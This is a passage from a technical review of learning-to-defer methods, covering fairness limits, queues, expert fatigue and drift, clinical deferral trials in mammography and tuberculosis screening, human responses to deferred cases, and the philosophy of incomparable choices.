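| Predict no reoffending | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Defer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The system defers the first defendant's case to an expert and predicts that the second defendant will reoffend. It reduces the difference between the groups by treating otherwise identical people differently, which some courts might not accept.

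A system can be unfair even when the model and the expert are each fair on their own. In another of Charusaie and Samadi's examples, the model and the expert each identify half of the positive cases in both groups. In the first group, they identify different halves, so a system that defers well finds every positive case. In the second group, they identify the same half, so the system finds only that half.

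To apply the method, a designer estimates the probabilities on one set of past cases and adjusts *k* on another until the system meets the limit. This is a simple search when there is one limit, because raising *k* never increases the limited quantity, but with several limits the designer has to try many combinations. Random draws settle ties. The system may still exceed the limit on new cases, but apart from errors in the estimated probabilities, the likely excess is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases used to adjust *k*.

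Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants. They used predictions by people who had read descriptions of 1,000 of the cases, whereas Madras and his co-authors had simulated the expert. They limited the difference between white and non-white defendants in the rate of predicted reoffending. Averaged over ten runs, the method achieved smaller differences than two earlier approaches, one that added a fairness penalty during training and one that shifted a system's scores after training. The method was not necessarily more accurate when the difference between the groups didn't matter. The experiment did not limit deferrals, so it tested the general rule on fairness but not on experts' limited time.

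## Queues, fatigue and changing availability

Ranking needs a whole batch of cases, but in an emergency department X-rays arrive one at a time, and each one that the system sends to the radiologist delays those after it. A fixed penalty per consultation leaves out this delay, which depends on how many cases are already waiting.

### The price of joining a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* divides time into rounds. In each round, a case may arrive, and the system either accepts the model's answer or defers the case. The experts may also finish some waiting cases. The queue length in the next round is the current length, plus one if the system deferred, minus the number of cases finished.

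The researchers assume that the experts are always right. In their experiments, a wrong answer from the model costs 1, deferring a case costs 0.25, and each waiting case adds a holding cost of 0.03 per round. The experts finish one case in 35% of rounds, so a case takes them 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9 rounds, on average. A case that finds *w* others waiting leaves after an average of (*w* + 1) / 0.35 rounds, and incurs the holding cost in all but the first. If no more cases arrive, the price of deferring is therefore

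0.25 + 0.03 × ((*w* + 1) / 0.35 − 1).

| Cases already waiting | Expected holding cost | Price of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of error on a case. The system should defer the case if the queue holds at most one other, and keep it if the queue is longer. With a fixed fee of 0.25, the system would defer the case even when four others are waiting, which adds 0.25 to the expected cost. A fixed fee of 0.65 would prevent that, but the system would then keep the case even when the queue is empty and the experts are idle.

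The cost of deferring is higher still when more cases are on their way, because the extra case delays them too. The optimal policy calculates this cost by working backwards from the last round. For each round and queue length, it takes the expected future cost with one more case in the queue, subtracts the expected future cost without it, and adds the 0.25. The result is a shadow price that changes with the queue. The system defers when the model's accuracy is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows.

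### Learning from answers that arrive late

In these experiments, a language model answers each question 20 times, and the number of answers that agree gives one of 21 levels of confidence. The system doesn't know at first how often the model is right at each level, so it has to learn this as it goes. It never finds out whether an answer was right unless it defers, and then only after an expert has reached the case. Each result it learns from therefore requires a consultation and lengthens the queue.

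This creates a trap. If the first few reviews at some level happen to go well, the system may start accepting every answer at that level, and then it gets no more reviews that could correct the mistake. The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, the lowest value still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If all *n* reviews at a level found the model right, the estimate is

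exp(−(log *T* + log log *T*) / *n*),

where *T* is the total number of rounds. With 100,000 rounds, the estimate is 0.25 after ten correct answers, 0.70 after 39 and 0.87 after 100. At the costs above, deferring never pays when accuracy is above 0.69, so 39 correct answers in a row are enough to make the system stop deferring at that level. The low estimates also have a side effect. They make the system expect many later deferrals, so it may overestimate the price of a place in the queue and keep a case it should defer.

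The researchers define regret as the algorithm's extra cost compared with the best policy that knows the model's accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. With *K* levels and *T* rounds, the regret grows at most in proportion to √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the bound. If every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, the regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

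They tested it on two collections of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with two language models of different sizes, and used the answer key as the expert. Agreement among the 20 answers was a good guide to accuracy on the mathematics problems but a poor one on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A method that treated the share of agreeing answers as the chance of being right did well on mathematics, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

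A less cautious variant of KL-PBD performed best in all six combinations, with as little as a quarter of the original's regret. Methods that ignored the queue did about as well when the experts finished each case before the next arrived, but generally did far worse when cases piled up.

### Long-run shares instead of waiting costs

An organisation may find it easier to say how much work each person should get than to put a price on waiting. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, it sets a target share of all cases for each agent, human or program, such as 90% for the model and 10% for the radiologist. Each agent's virtual queue holds no waiting cases, only a tally that rises by 1 when the agent gets a case, falls by the target share after every case, and never goes below zero. The system gives each case to the agent with the highest

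estimated accuracy − η × tally,

where η sets how strictly the system enforces the targets. In the main experiments it was 0.5.

Suppose both tallies start at zero and the first case goes to the radiologist. Her tally rises to 0.9, which makes her price 0.45. Each case the model then takes lowers her price by 0.05 and raises the model's by the same amount. After five such cases, her price is 0.20 and the model's is 0.25, so she gets the next case unless the model's accuracy on it is more than 0.05 higher than hers. A larger η keeps the tallies smaller but weakens the guarantee on accuracy.

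A single budget for all consultations does not set each expert's share. Suppose three radiologists charge the same fee, and the budget covers 30% of cases. If one of them is the most accurate on every case, she gets the whole 30%. With a target of 10% each, she gets only 10%. The targets, including 70% for the model, add up to 100%, so each is a minimum as well as a maximum, and a radiologist gets her 10% even if the model is more accurate on every case. The targets are also long-run averages, so she may get a second case before she has finished the first.

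In one experiment, the agents were two classifiers, each trained on tissue images from a different hospital. The system divided 2,000 images from a third hospital equally between them and erred on about 23% while it learned each classifier's strengths. An optimistic benchmark, which had no limits and learned those strengths from the test images themselves, erred on 16%. On another dataset, assigning 100 cases at a time lowered the error slightly, but very large batches raised it because the system learned nothing until a batch was finished.

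Using the current estimates without deliberate exploration worked as well here as a method that explored, although the same approach failed in the queue of deferred questions. The difference is that the target shares here keep every agent receiving cases, so the system keeps learning about all of them.

### Planning for an expert who tires

Deferring a case can make the expert less accurate on later ones, even when the expert charges nothing and no case has to wait. Suppose a radiologist errs on 5% of images when she is fresh and on 30% after reading one. The model has a 20% chance of error on the first image and a 45% chance on the second. Deferring looks worthwhile each time because she is more accurate than the model on both images. Sending her both lowers the expected number of errors by 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, compared with leaving both to the model. Sending her only the second, while she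 is fresh, lowers it by 0.40.

FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, learns to plan ahead in this way. It treats a working session as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each one can change the situation for the next, with limits on some total. The situation is the current image and the number of images the expert has read so far, which rises by one with each deferral. The system receives a reward of 1 for each correct decision, by either the model or the expert, and must keep the share of deferred images between two limits, such as 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system defers too much or too little.

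The researchers built the expert's accuracy curve from two pieces. It first rises with the square of the number of images read, up to a peak, and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

lowest accuracy + (peak − lowest accuracy) / (1 + exp(*k* × (images read − midpoint))),

where *k* sets how steep the decline is. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 200 images, starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after five images, and falls to 72.5% after 100 and about 50% after 150.

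The researchers cite Newell and Rosenbloom's work on how people acquire skills for the rise, and a study by Estes of how people perceive their mental workload for the decline. They did not fit either part of the curve to records of experts' accuracy. The rise also matches Newell and Rosenbloom's law of practice only loosely, because that law describes improvement that is fastest at the start, whereas FALCON's curve rises slowest there. The researchers trained the system with simulated experts who had many different curves, drawn from ranges chosen for each dataset. For photographs in 100 classes, the starting accuracy was between 70% and 90% and the lowest between 40% and 50%.

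The next table compares FALCON on those photographs with the best of four methods that treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. The researchers trained every method on the relevant curve. The score is roughly the average accuracy across all deferral rates.

| Simulated expert | Best fixed-accuracy method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.78 | 79.58 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.10 | 76.93 |
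| Tires quickly | 67.36 | 72.36 |

FALCON used the number of images the expert had read, which explains some of its lead. To test whether planning also helped, the researchers gave one of the older methods a memory and an estimate of the expert's workload. These additions improved the older method's results when the expert handled few images but worsened them when she handled many. FALCON still performed better at every deferral rate.

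One test modeled the simulated expert's fatigue on a 1997 study of real mammogram readers, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 images, with no improvement at the start. FALCON was again the most accurate method. But the expert's errors depended only on her workload and not on the image, so the test is weak evidence of how FALCON would perform with a radiologist who tires mainly on difficult cases. The model also assumes that every image is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session.

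### Learning from the expert's recent answers

An expert's accuracy may also change for reasons other than the number of cases handled, such as a lunch break. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) therefore assume no particular curve for accuracy over a session in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their main system uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence. For each case, the network receives the image and whether the expert's last known answer was right. They also built a simpler system with a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so the tenth image has its own deferral rule.

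The first experiment tested both systems on sequences of 50 small photographs, with simulated experts that copied the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

| Method | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
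| Recurrent network | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

Most of the gain came from learning when in a session each annotator tends to do badly. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.36 percentage points. It helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points when the first annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. On the annotators' real answers, the recurrent network beat the method that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the 0.8-point gain can't be distinguished from chance.

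On chest X-rays, the simulated expert's accuracy varied over the working week, following a pattern from a study of trainee radiologists. The score was the chance that the system rates a random image with a finding above a random image without one. The recurrent network raised this score from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the changes in accuracy to bring out differences between the methods, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller.

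The system receives the expert's answers only on cases it defers, so if it stops consulting a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records of whether her answers were correct to monitor her, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer.

### Experts who come and go

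*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) makes such occasional checks part of the method and also allows the team to change from case to case. In each round, the system sees the case and a list of available experts. It usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random among all the classes and available experts. It then learns only whether the chosen answer was right and what it cost. The system gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to ask for, as in the budgeted method for collecting training answers.

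In the main experiment, the system chose at random with a probability of 50% for the first 400 cases. The probability fell to about 3% by the 100,000th case. A clinic could hardly accept this, since a random action may be a random diagnosis. It could instead randomize only whether to consult someone and whom, but the method's guarantees do not cover that version.

Those guarantees compare the system with the best single rule in hindsight, among rules that compute scores as weighted sums of the inputs. The regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of cases, so the bound quadruples when *T* grows eightfold. The bound assumes that one such rule can minimise the surrogate loss on every case at once. A system with low regret can still do badly if the best single rule does badly.

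Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, √*T*, for cases where one action has nearly all of the total weight. The classes' weights add up to 1 and an expert's weight is 1 minus her expected cost, so no expert can have more than half the total. The faster rate therefore applies only when no available expert is worth asking.

The main experiment used three simulated experts and 100,000 news stories on four topics. Each expert was always right on two topics and guessed on the other two. The experts' topics and availability changed over time. The first expert, for example, moved from the first two topics to the last two. The system mostly consulted experts on stories they could classify, and its overall accuracy rose while their skills were changing. In another test, with labels from human annotators and a fee of 0.05, the system had a lower average loss and higher accuracy than a method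 based on the model's confidence.

### What each method needs in advance

The five methods require different information before a clinic could use them.

| Method | Needed in advance | Learned during use |
|---|---|---|
| *To Defer or Not to Defer?* | Costs of errors, deferring and waiting; the queue's maximum length; the number of rounds | The model's accuracy at each level of confidence |
| *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* | Each agent's target share | Each agent's accuracy on different kinds of cases |
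| *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* | A realistic range of fatigue curves; limits on deferral; past cases with correct answers | Nothing, apart from the count of cases read |
| Mou and colleagues | The expert's answers and the correct answers at every point in past sessions | Whether her recent answers were right |
| Dang and colleagues | The scale of the fees, and who is available for each case | How good every class and expert is as a choice |

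The main guarantees for the queue also assume known values for how often each level of confidence occurs and how fast the experts work. The √(*KT*) bound still holds if the system estimates these values by observation.

The method with target shares and the one for changing teams both assume that the correct answer arrives right after each decision. In breast screening, the answer can take years. FALCON avoids this problem because it needs no feedback during use, but it can't detect when a radiologist's real curve is unlike those used in training.

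None of the five methods accounts for both a queue of waiting cases and an expert who tires. On a busy day, a radiologist has more cases waiting and has already read more, so a deferred case waits longer and is read by someone more tired. A system that accounts for only the queue or only her fatigue will send her too many cases when she is least able to handle them.

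## Tests with human experts

Most of the evidence for learning to defer, like FALCON's fatigue curves, does not come from people working with a deferral system. Published tests usually replace the expert with a program or with stored answers that people gave earlier for another purpose. A program, such as one of DeCCaF's synthetic fraud analysts, makes errors in whatever pattern the researcher chose.

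Stored answers contain mistakes that people actually made. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard collections, including galaxy photographs with answers from 30 people each and tweets labeled by three annotators. When the system defers a case in a test, the researchers look up one of these answers and count it as the expert's. But the annotator usually gave it without knowing about any model. In real use, she would receive only the cases the model passes on, which tend to be harder and may contain a different mix of classes, and she might be told why she was getting them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) points out that most earlier work assumes she would answer the same way in both situations.

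### Deferral on archived scans

Clinical tests of deferral have mostly used stored answers too. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presents a system called CoDoC. CoDoC works with a finished diagnostic model and receives only that model's confidence score for each scan. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, then defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they do better.

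The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion when needed. When CoDoC deferred to this whole procedure, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, sensitivity was 68.3% instead of 67.6%, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These specificities imply about a fifth fewer false positives, not the 25% stated in the abstract.

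At another setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity by 3.4 percentage points and lowered specificity by 1.0 point. Per 1,000 women, it would find about 0.5 more cancers and raise 10 more false alarms. For a clinic that counts a missed cancer as 20 times worse than a false alarm, these effects almost cancel out, so most of the benefit would be less work for radiologists.

Deferral did not always help. In Dhaka, 23,954 people had chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three commercial models, but did not significantly improve the other two, which were the most accurate. To see how well any rule based on the confidence score could do, the researchers then trained a much more flexible rule directly on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even that rule did hardly better than the two models alone.

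CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every English radiologist whose answers the researchers had left out of training. However, CoDoC never actually deferred a scan to these radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated deployment, and that prospective studies are needed to measure how clinicians and the system affect each other.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later paper, describes a similar system for grading liver scarring. The model was better at grading early scarring and the radiologists at grading cirrhosis. When the scans were divided between them, radiologists made 73.7% to 92.0% fewer assessments. This supports the general approach but does not validate CoDoC itself.

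### A randomised trial of one reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the Swedish MASAI trial. As women came in for screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 of them to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, those scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

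The trial did not test learning to defer, because a radiologist read every examination and the AI never decided alone, and because the trial used a fixed cut-off instead of a learned estimate of how much a second reader would add. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, so the results don't separate the effect of that help from the effect of using fewer readers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at a screening and diagnosed before the next one, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it did not show that AI support lowers the rate.

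Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers were only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. According to the same paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

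The results also depend on the software version. On Norwegian mammograms, a newer version of the AI scored 93.5% of the cancers found at screening as 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. An update can therefore change which women go to a second reader, even if the cut-off stays the same.

### Readings saved and errors made

The next table compares the English simulation with MASAI per 1,000 women screened. The reading counts for MASAI are based on an assumed two readings per woman in the standard group and the 44% workload reduction that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports.

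| Procedure | Readings | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English archive, standard reading | 2,100 | 5.2 | 38 |
| English archive, CoDoC | 700 | 5.1 | 31 |
| MASAI, standard reading | 2,000 | 1.8 | 15 |
| MASAI, AI support | 1,120 | 1.6 | 15 |

The English figures count cancers over a longer period, so only the comparisons within each study are meaningful. CoDoC appears to save more work than MASAI, but its error rates rest on the assumption that radiologists would have read the deferred mammograms exactly as they did in the past. MASAI's error rates come from radiologists who were using the system.

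Counting readings also tends to overstate the time saved, because the cases left to people are harder. Bondi and colleagues studied a project that sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They estimate that deferring 1% of the photographs would cut people's work from 302 hours a month to about three. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, although they estimate that an easy one takes one second. If the other 99% are easy, the original workload is about 33 hours. For CoDoC, if the deferred third of mammograms took twice as long to read as the rest, it would save 50% of the reading time instead of 67%.

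### How people answer deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose the set so that the model's own prediction was wrong on half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

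Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the notice of deferral. The researchers suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not test this explanation. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions could change fewer answers than its wrong ones.

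When participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, so they were close to guessing where their help would have mattered most. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice, but they responded to the prediction differently from the other participants. The researchers do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

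A system can also show its prediction only in some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting defendants' risk before trial. Their system showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate, and people predicted better than when they always saw the score. The person still made every decision, so the experiment tested advice rather than deferral.

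Pesenti and colleagues studied the mix of cases that a person receives. Deferral can skew this mix because a model tends to be less sure of classes that were rare in its training data. When three standard methods each deferred 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they deferred between 38.1% and 48.3% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, which was the rare class.

To find out how a skewed mix of classes affects people, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, and told them that a model had deferred these photographs. One group received equal numbers of both types, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and the third received 90% non-smooth ones. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

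| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind was common in their set and better on the rare kind. When the two kinds are weighted equally, accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the researchers found no significant overall effect of the mix. But nine in ten cases in a skewed set are of the common kind, so people given such a set make more errors in total.

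The likely reason is that participants expected a more even mix. Judging from the accuracy figures, people in the group with 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who distrust a long run of identical answers in a multiple-choice test. In the skewed groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

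Radiologists may react differently because they know that cancer is rare. Research on visual search has found the opposite effect, that people tend to miss things that seldom appear, and one study found it in breast screening. A radiologist might miss fewer cancers if deferral raises their share among the mammograms she reads. Neither experiment on deferred cases used radiologists, so we can't infer from them which effect would be stronger in a clinic.

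### When deferral changes the expert's accuracy

The deferral rule assumes that deferring a case does not affect the expert's chance of error, *e*. The usual loss, as in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), takes the human's prediction as given. If deferring changes how well experts answer, *e* depends on the rule and on the message that comes with each case.

In the wildlife experiment, the model's chance of error was 0.50 by design. With no message, people's chance of error was 0.416, so deferring to them reduced the chance of error by 0.084. With the notice of deferral, people's chance of error was 0.381, a reduction of 0.119. At a fee of 0.10, deferring is worthwhile only with the notice. A system that estimated *e* from answers given without the notice would classify these photographs itself, even though deferring them with the notice would lower its expected loss.

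The mix of cases can cause the opposite mistake, where the system defers cases it should keep. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of error on galaxies that look smooth, and the fee is again 0.10. In the evenly mixed group, people erred on 28% of smooth galaxies, so deferring appears to cost 0.38 and the system defers them. If the deferred set then becomes 90% smooth, people err on 38% of the smooth galaxies and deferring costs 0.48, more than the model's 0.40.

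Retraining on the new answers may not solve the problem. The system would now keep the smooth galaxies, the mix would become more even, and people's accuracy would recover. Deferring the smooth galaxies would then look worthwhile again, so the system could alternate between the two rules. The best policy might be to defer only some of them. To find it, the system has to account for how each deferred case affects the expert's other answers, much as it would have to count the delay to other cases when adding one to a queue.

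To estimate *e* correctly, a clinic therefore needs answers from radiologists who are receiving deferred cases, with the same message and roughly the same mix of cases as in everyday use. It would have to check the estimate again after changing any of these. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, or modelling how the mix affects their accuracy, but they tested neither.

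The effect of a message on overall accuracy depends on how often the system defers. In the wildlife experiment, a message changed accuracy on deferred cases by 3.5 points. An effect of that size changes overall accuracy by only 0.035 points if the system defers 1% of cases, but by about 1.2 points if it defers a third, which is roughly the share in the English simulation. A 1.2-point change is larger than the difference between the best and worst surrogate losses in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues.

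## Telling incomparability from uncertainty

The tests on mammograms, wildlife photographs and galaxies all scored people against a correct answer, which the deferral rule also needs. Other choices are hard because neither option is better than the other, but the two are not equally good either. A system has to recognise such a choice before handing it to a person, and it can't do so from the usual signs of a doubtful case.

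*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Suppose Lisbon costs €600 and Barcelona €750, and a traveller rates Barcelona's architecture 9 out of 10 and Lisbon's 5.

She might have no favourite because of predictive uncertainty, which is doubt about which answer is correct when a correct answer exists. If she cares only about price and hasn't seen the fares, one of the cities is the right choice, but she doesn't know which. She might instead be indifferent, meaning that the two trips are equally good for her, as they would be if four extra points of architecture were worth exactly €150 to her. Or she might know all the prices and buildings, find neither trip better, and still not regard them as equally good. The trips are then incomparable, which Wang calls "incommensurable".

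Standard decision theory rules out incomparability with the completeness axiom, which states that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers now deny that rationality requires completeness.

Incomparability is a relation between two options, not between two objectives. Money and architecture are very different, but if Lisbon were only €5 cheaper, the traveller would choose Barcelona without hesitation. Wang makes the same point with two bundles of fruit, one of three apples and four oranges and the other of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper might be indifferent between them, while another shopper with different preferences finds them incomparable.

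### The small improvement test

Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell incomparability from indifference. Suppose the traveller prefers neither trip, and the airline takes €20 off the Lisbon trip. She prefers the discounted trip to the original one. If the original trip and Barcelona were equally good, the discounted trip would also be better than Barcelona. If she still has no preference between the discounted trip and Barcelona, the original two were not equally good, so they were incomparable.

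The improvement has to be large enough for her to care about, but small enough that it wouldn't decide her choice if the trips were incomparable. A one-cent discount may not give her a preference even if she is indifferent, and a €400 discount would probably make her choose Lisbon even if the original trips were incomparable.

The test is less reliable at separating incomparability from uncertainty. Suppose a traveller wants the cheaper trip but has only rough estimates of the costs. Her best guess is that they are equal, with a standard deviation of €100 on the difference. A €20 discount on Lisbon raises the chance that it is cheaper from 50% to about 58%, so she still can't say which trip is cheaper. But if asked which she would rather book, she should now pick Lisbon, because its expected cost is €20 lower. The result of the test therefore depends on which question she is asked, whereas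 a traveller with incomparable options can't answer either one.

A clearer test is whether more information would settle the choice. The uncertain traveller's doubt ends once she sees the fares, but the other traveller has already seen them. Wang takes a more serious example from Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

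The information that would remove uncertainty can also arrive after the decision. A blurred mammogram may be unreadable today, but a biopsy will eventually show whether there was a cancer. This is still predictive uncertainty, because some fact settles it. A million records of past holidays would help a system forecast fares, but would not settle how many euros a point of architecture should be worth to this traveller.

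### The epistemicist reply

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), whose account Wang adopts, call two options incomparable if a person's values permit preferring either one. Suppose the traveller's values let her count a point of architecture as worth anything from €30 to €50, which is her range of permissible weights. At €30 a point, Barcelona's four extra points are worth €120, less than the €150 that Lisbon saves. At €50 a point, they are worth €200, more than Lisbon saves, so she can reasonably prefer either city.

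Epistemicists disagree, and hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. On this view, exactly one rate is right for the traveller, perhaps €41 a point, and the range from €30 to €50 only describes her ignorance. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without argument.

An epistemicist can explain the small improvement test too. Barcelona is better if the true rate is above €37.50 (€150 divided by four), and the €20 discount raises this threshold to €42.50. If the traveller doesn't know whether the true rate is above or below either figure, she will have no settled view before or after the discount. The main difficulty for the epistemicist is to explain what makes €41 the right rate and not €40, when the traveller already knows everything about the two cities and can find nothing in her own values that decides it.

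The disagreement matters for deferral because the ordinary deferral rule still applies on the epistemicist view. Suppose every rate from €30 to €50 is equally likely to be the true one. At the average rate of €40, Barcelona is better by €10, so a system acting alone should book Barcelona. This is a mistake only if the true rate is below €37.50. The probability of that is 37.5%, and the average loss in those cases is €15. Asking someone who knows the true rate is therefore worth 0.375 × €15, or about €5.60, and the system should ask if the consultation fee is lower than that.

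If the range instead consists of permissible weights, no rate in the range makes booking Barcelona a mistake, and the €5.60 measures nothing. Averaging the rates would also commit the traveller to €40 a point, a figure that her values do not single out.

Even if epistemicism is true and there is a correct way to weigh money against architecture, a system would struggle to learn it from records. No test or later event reveals the correct weighting, so the records lack the labels that training requires.

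### Why low confidence and non-dominance are not enough

Suppose a system with confidence-based rejection predicts which of two cities a traveller will book a trip to, and gives each a 50% chance. The prediction would be the same whether she was uncertain, indifferent or faced with incomparable options.

Entropy has the same problem. It measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities, by adding up −*p* × log₂(*p*) over the options. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 1 bit, while 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits. Wang points out that both uncertainty and equality can make the probabilities even, so high entropy does not show that the options are incomparable. The same applies to perplexity, a related measure for language models.

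Low entropy in a system's predictions doesn't rule out incomparability. If a booking site lists Lisbon above other cities, and most travellers without a preference click on the first result, a system trained on the site's records might predict Lisbon with 90% probability, even though the cities are incomparable for most of the site's customers.

Another candidate is the absence of dominance, but it proves little. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If Barcelona also cost €600, it would dominate Lisbon, and the two could not be incomparable for someone who cares only about price and architecture. But a choice can be easy even when neither option dominates. Wang gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody would find that choice hard, yet neither option dominates, because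 the cake is better in one respect.

The table compares the two signals on four pairs of trips, with invented predictions.

| Pair of trips | Relation | Predicted choice | Does one dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon saves €150 | Incomparable | 50% each | No |
| Lisbon saves €5 | Barcelona is better | 95% Barcelona | No |
| Two identical trips to Lisbon | Equally good | 50% each | No |
| Only price matters, fares unknown | One is better | 50% each | Yes, but the system can't tell which |

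A test that required both low confidence and no dominance would exclude the second and fourth pairs but keep the identical trips. It would also flag a traveller who values architecture at exactly €40 a point but hasn't seen the fares.

Dominance is still useful for narrowing a choice. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and the distances organs travelled. They could discard every dominated policy, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The remaining policies need not be incomparable. One might save a few kilometres of transport but cause many more deaths than another, and every permissible weighting would then rank it lower.

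### Can an optimiser detect incomparability?

Wang argues that AI agents cannot identify incomparable options because they are optimisers, and calls this the Identification Problem. He considers two ways of optimising for several objectives.

A system can combine its objectives into a single score. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, typically adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Every option gets a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A system that values architecture at €37.50 a point gives Lisbon and Barcelona the same score, but a one-euro discount breaks the tie, so the small improvement test will always classify the system's ties as indifference.

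The other way, Pareto optimisation, removes dominated options and keeps the rest. It keeps both Lisbon and Barcelona, but it also keeps pairs that are equally good and pairs in which one option is clearly better. Wang adds that no later step in the usual process distinguishes these cases.

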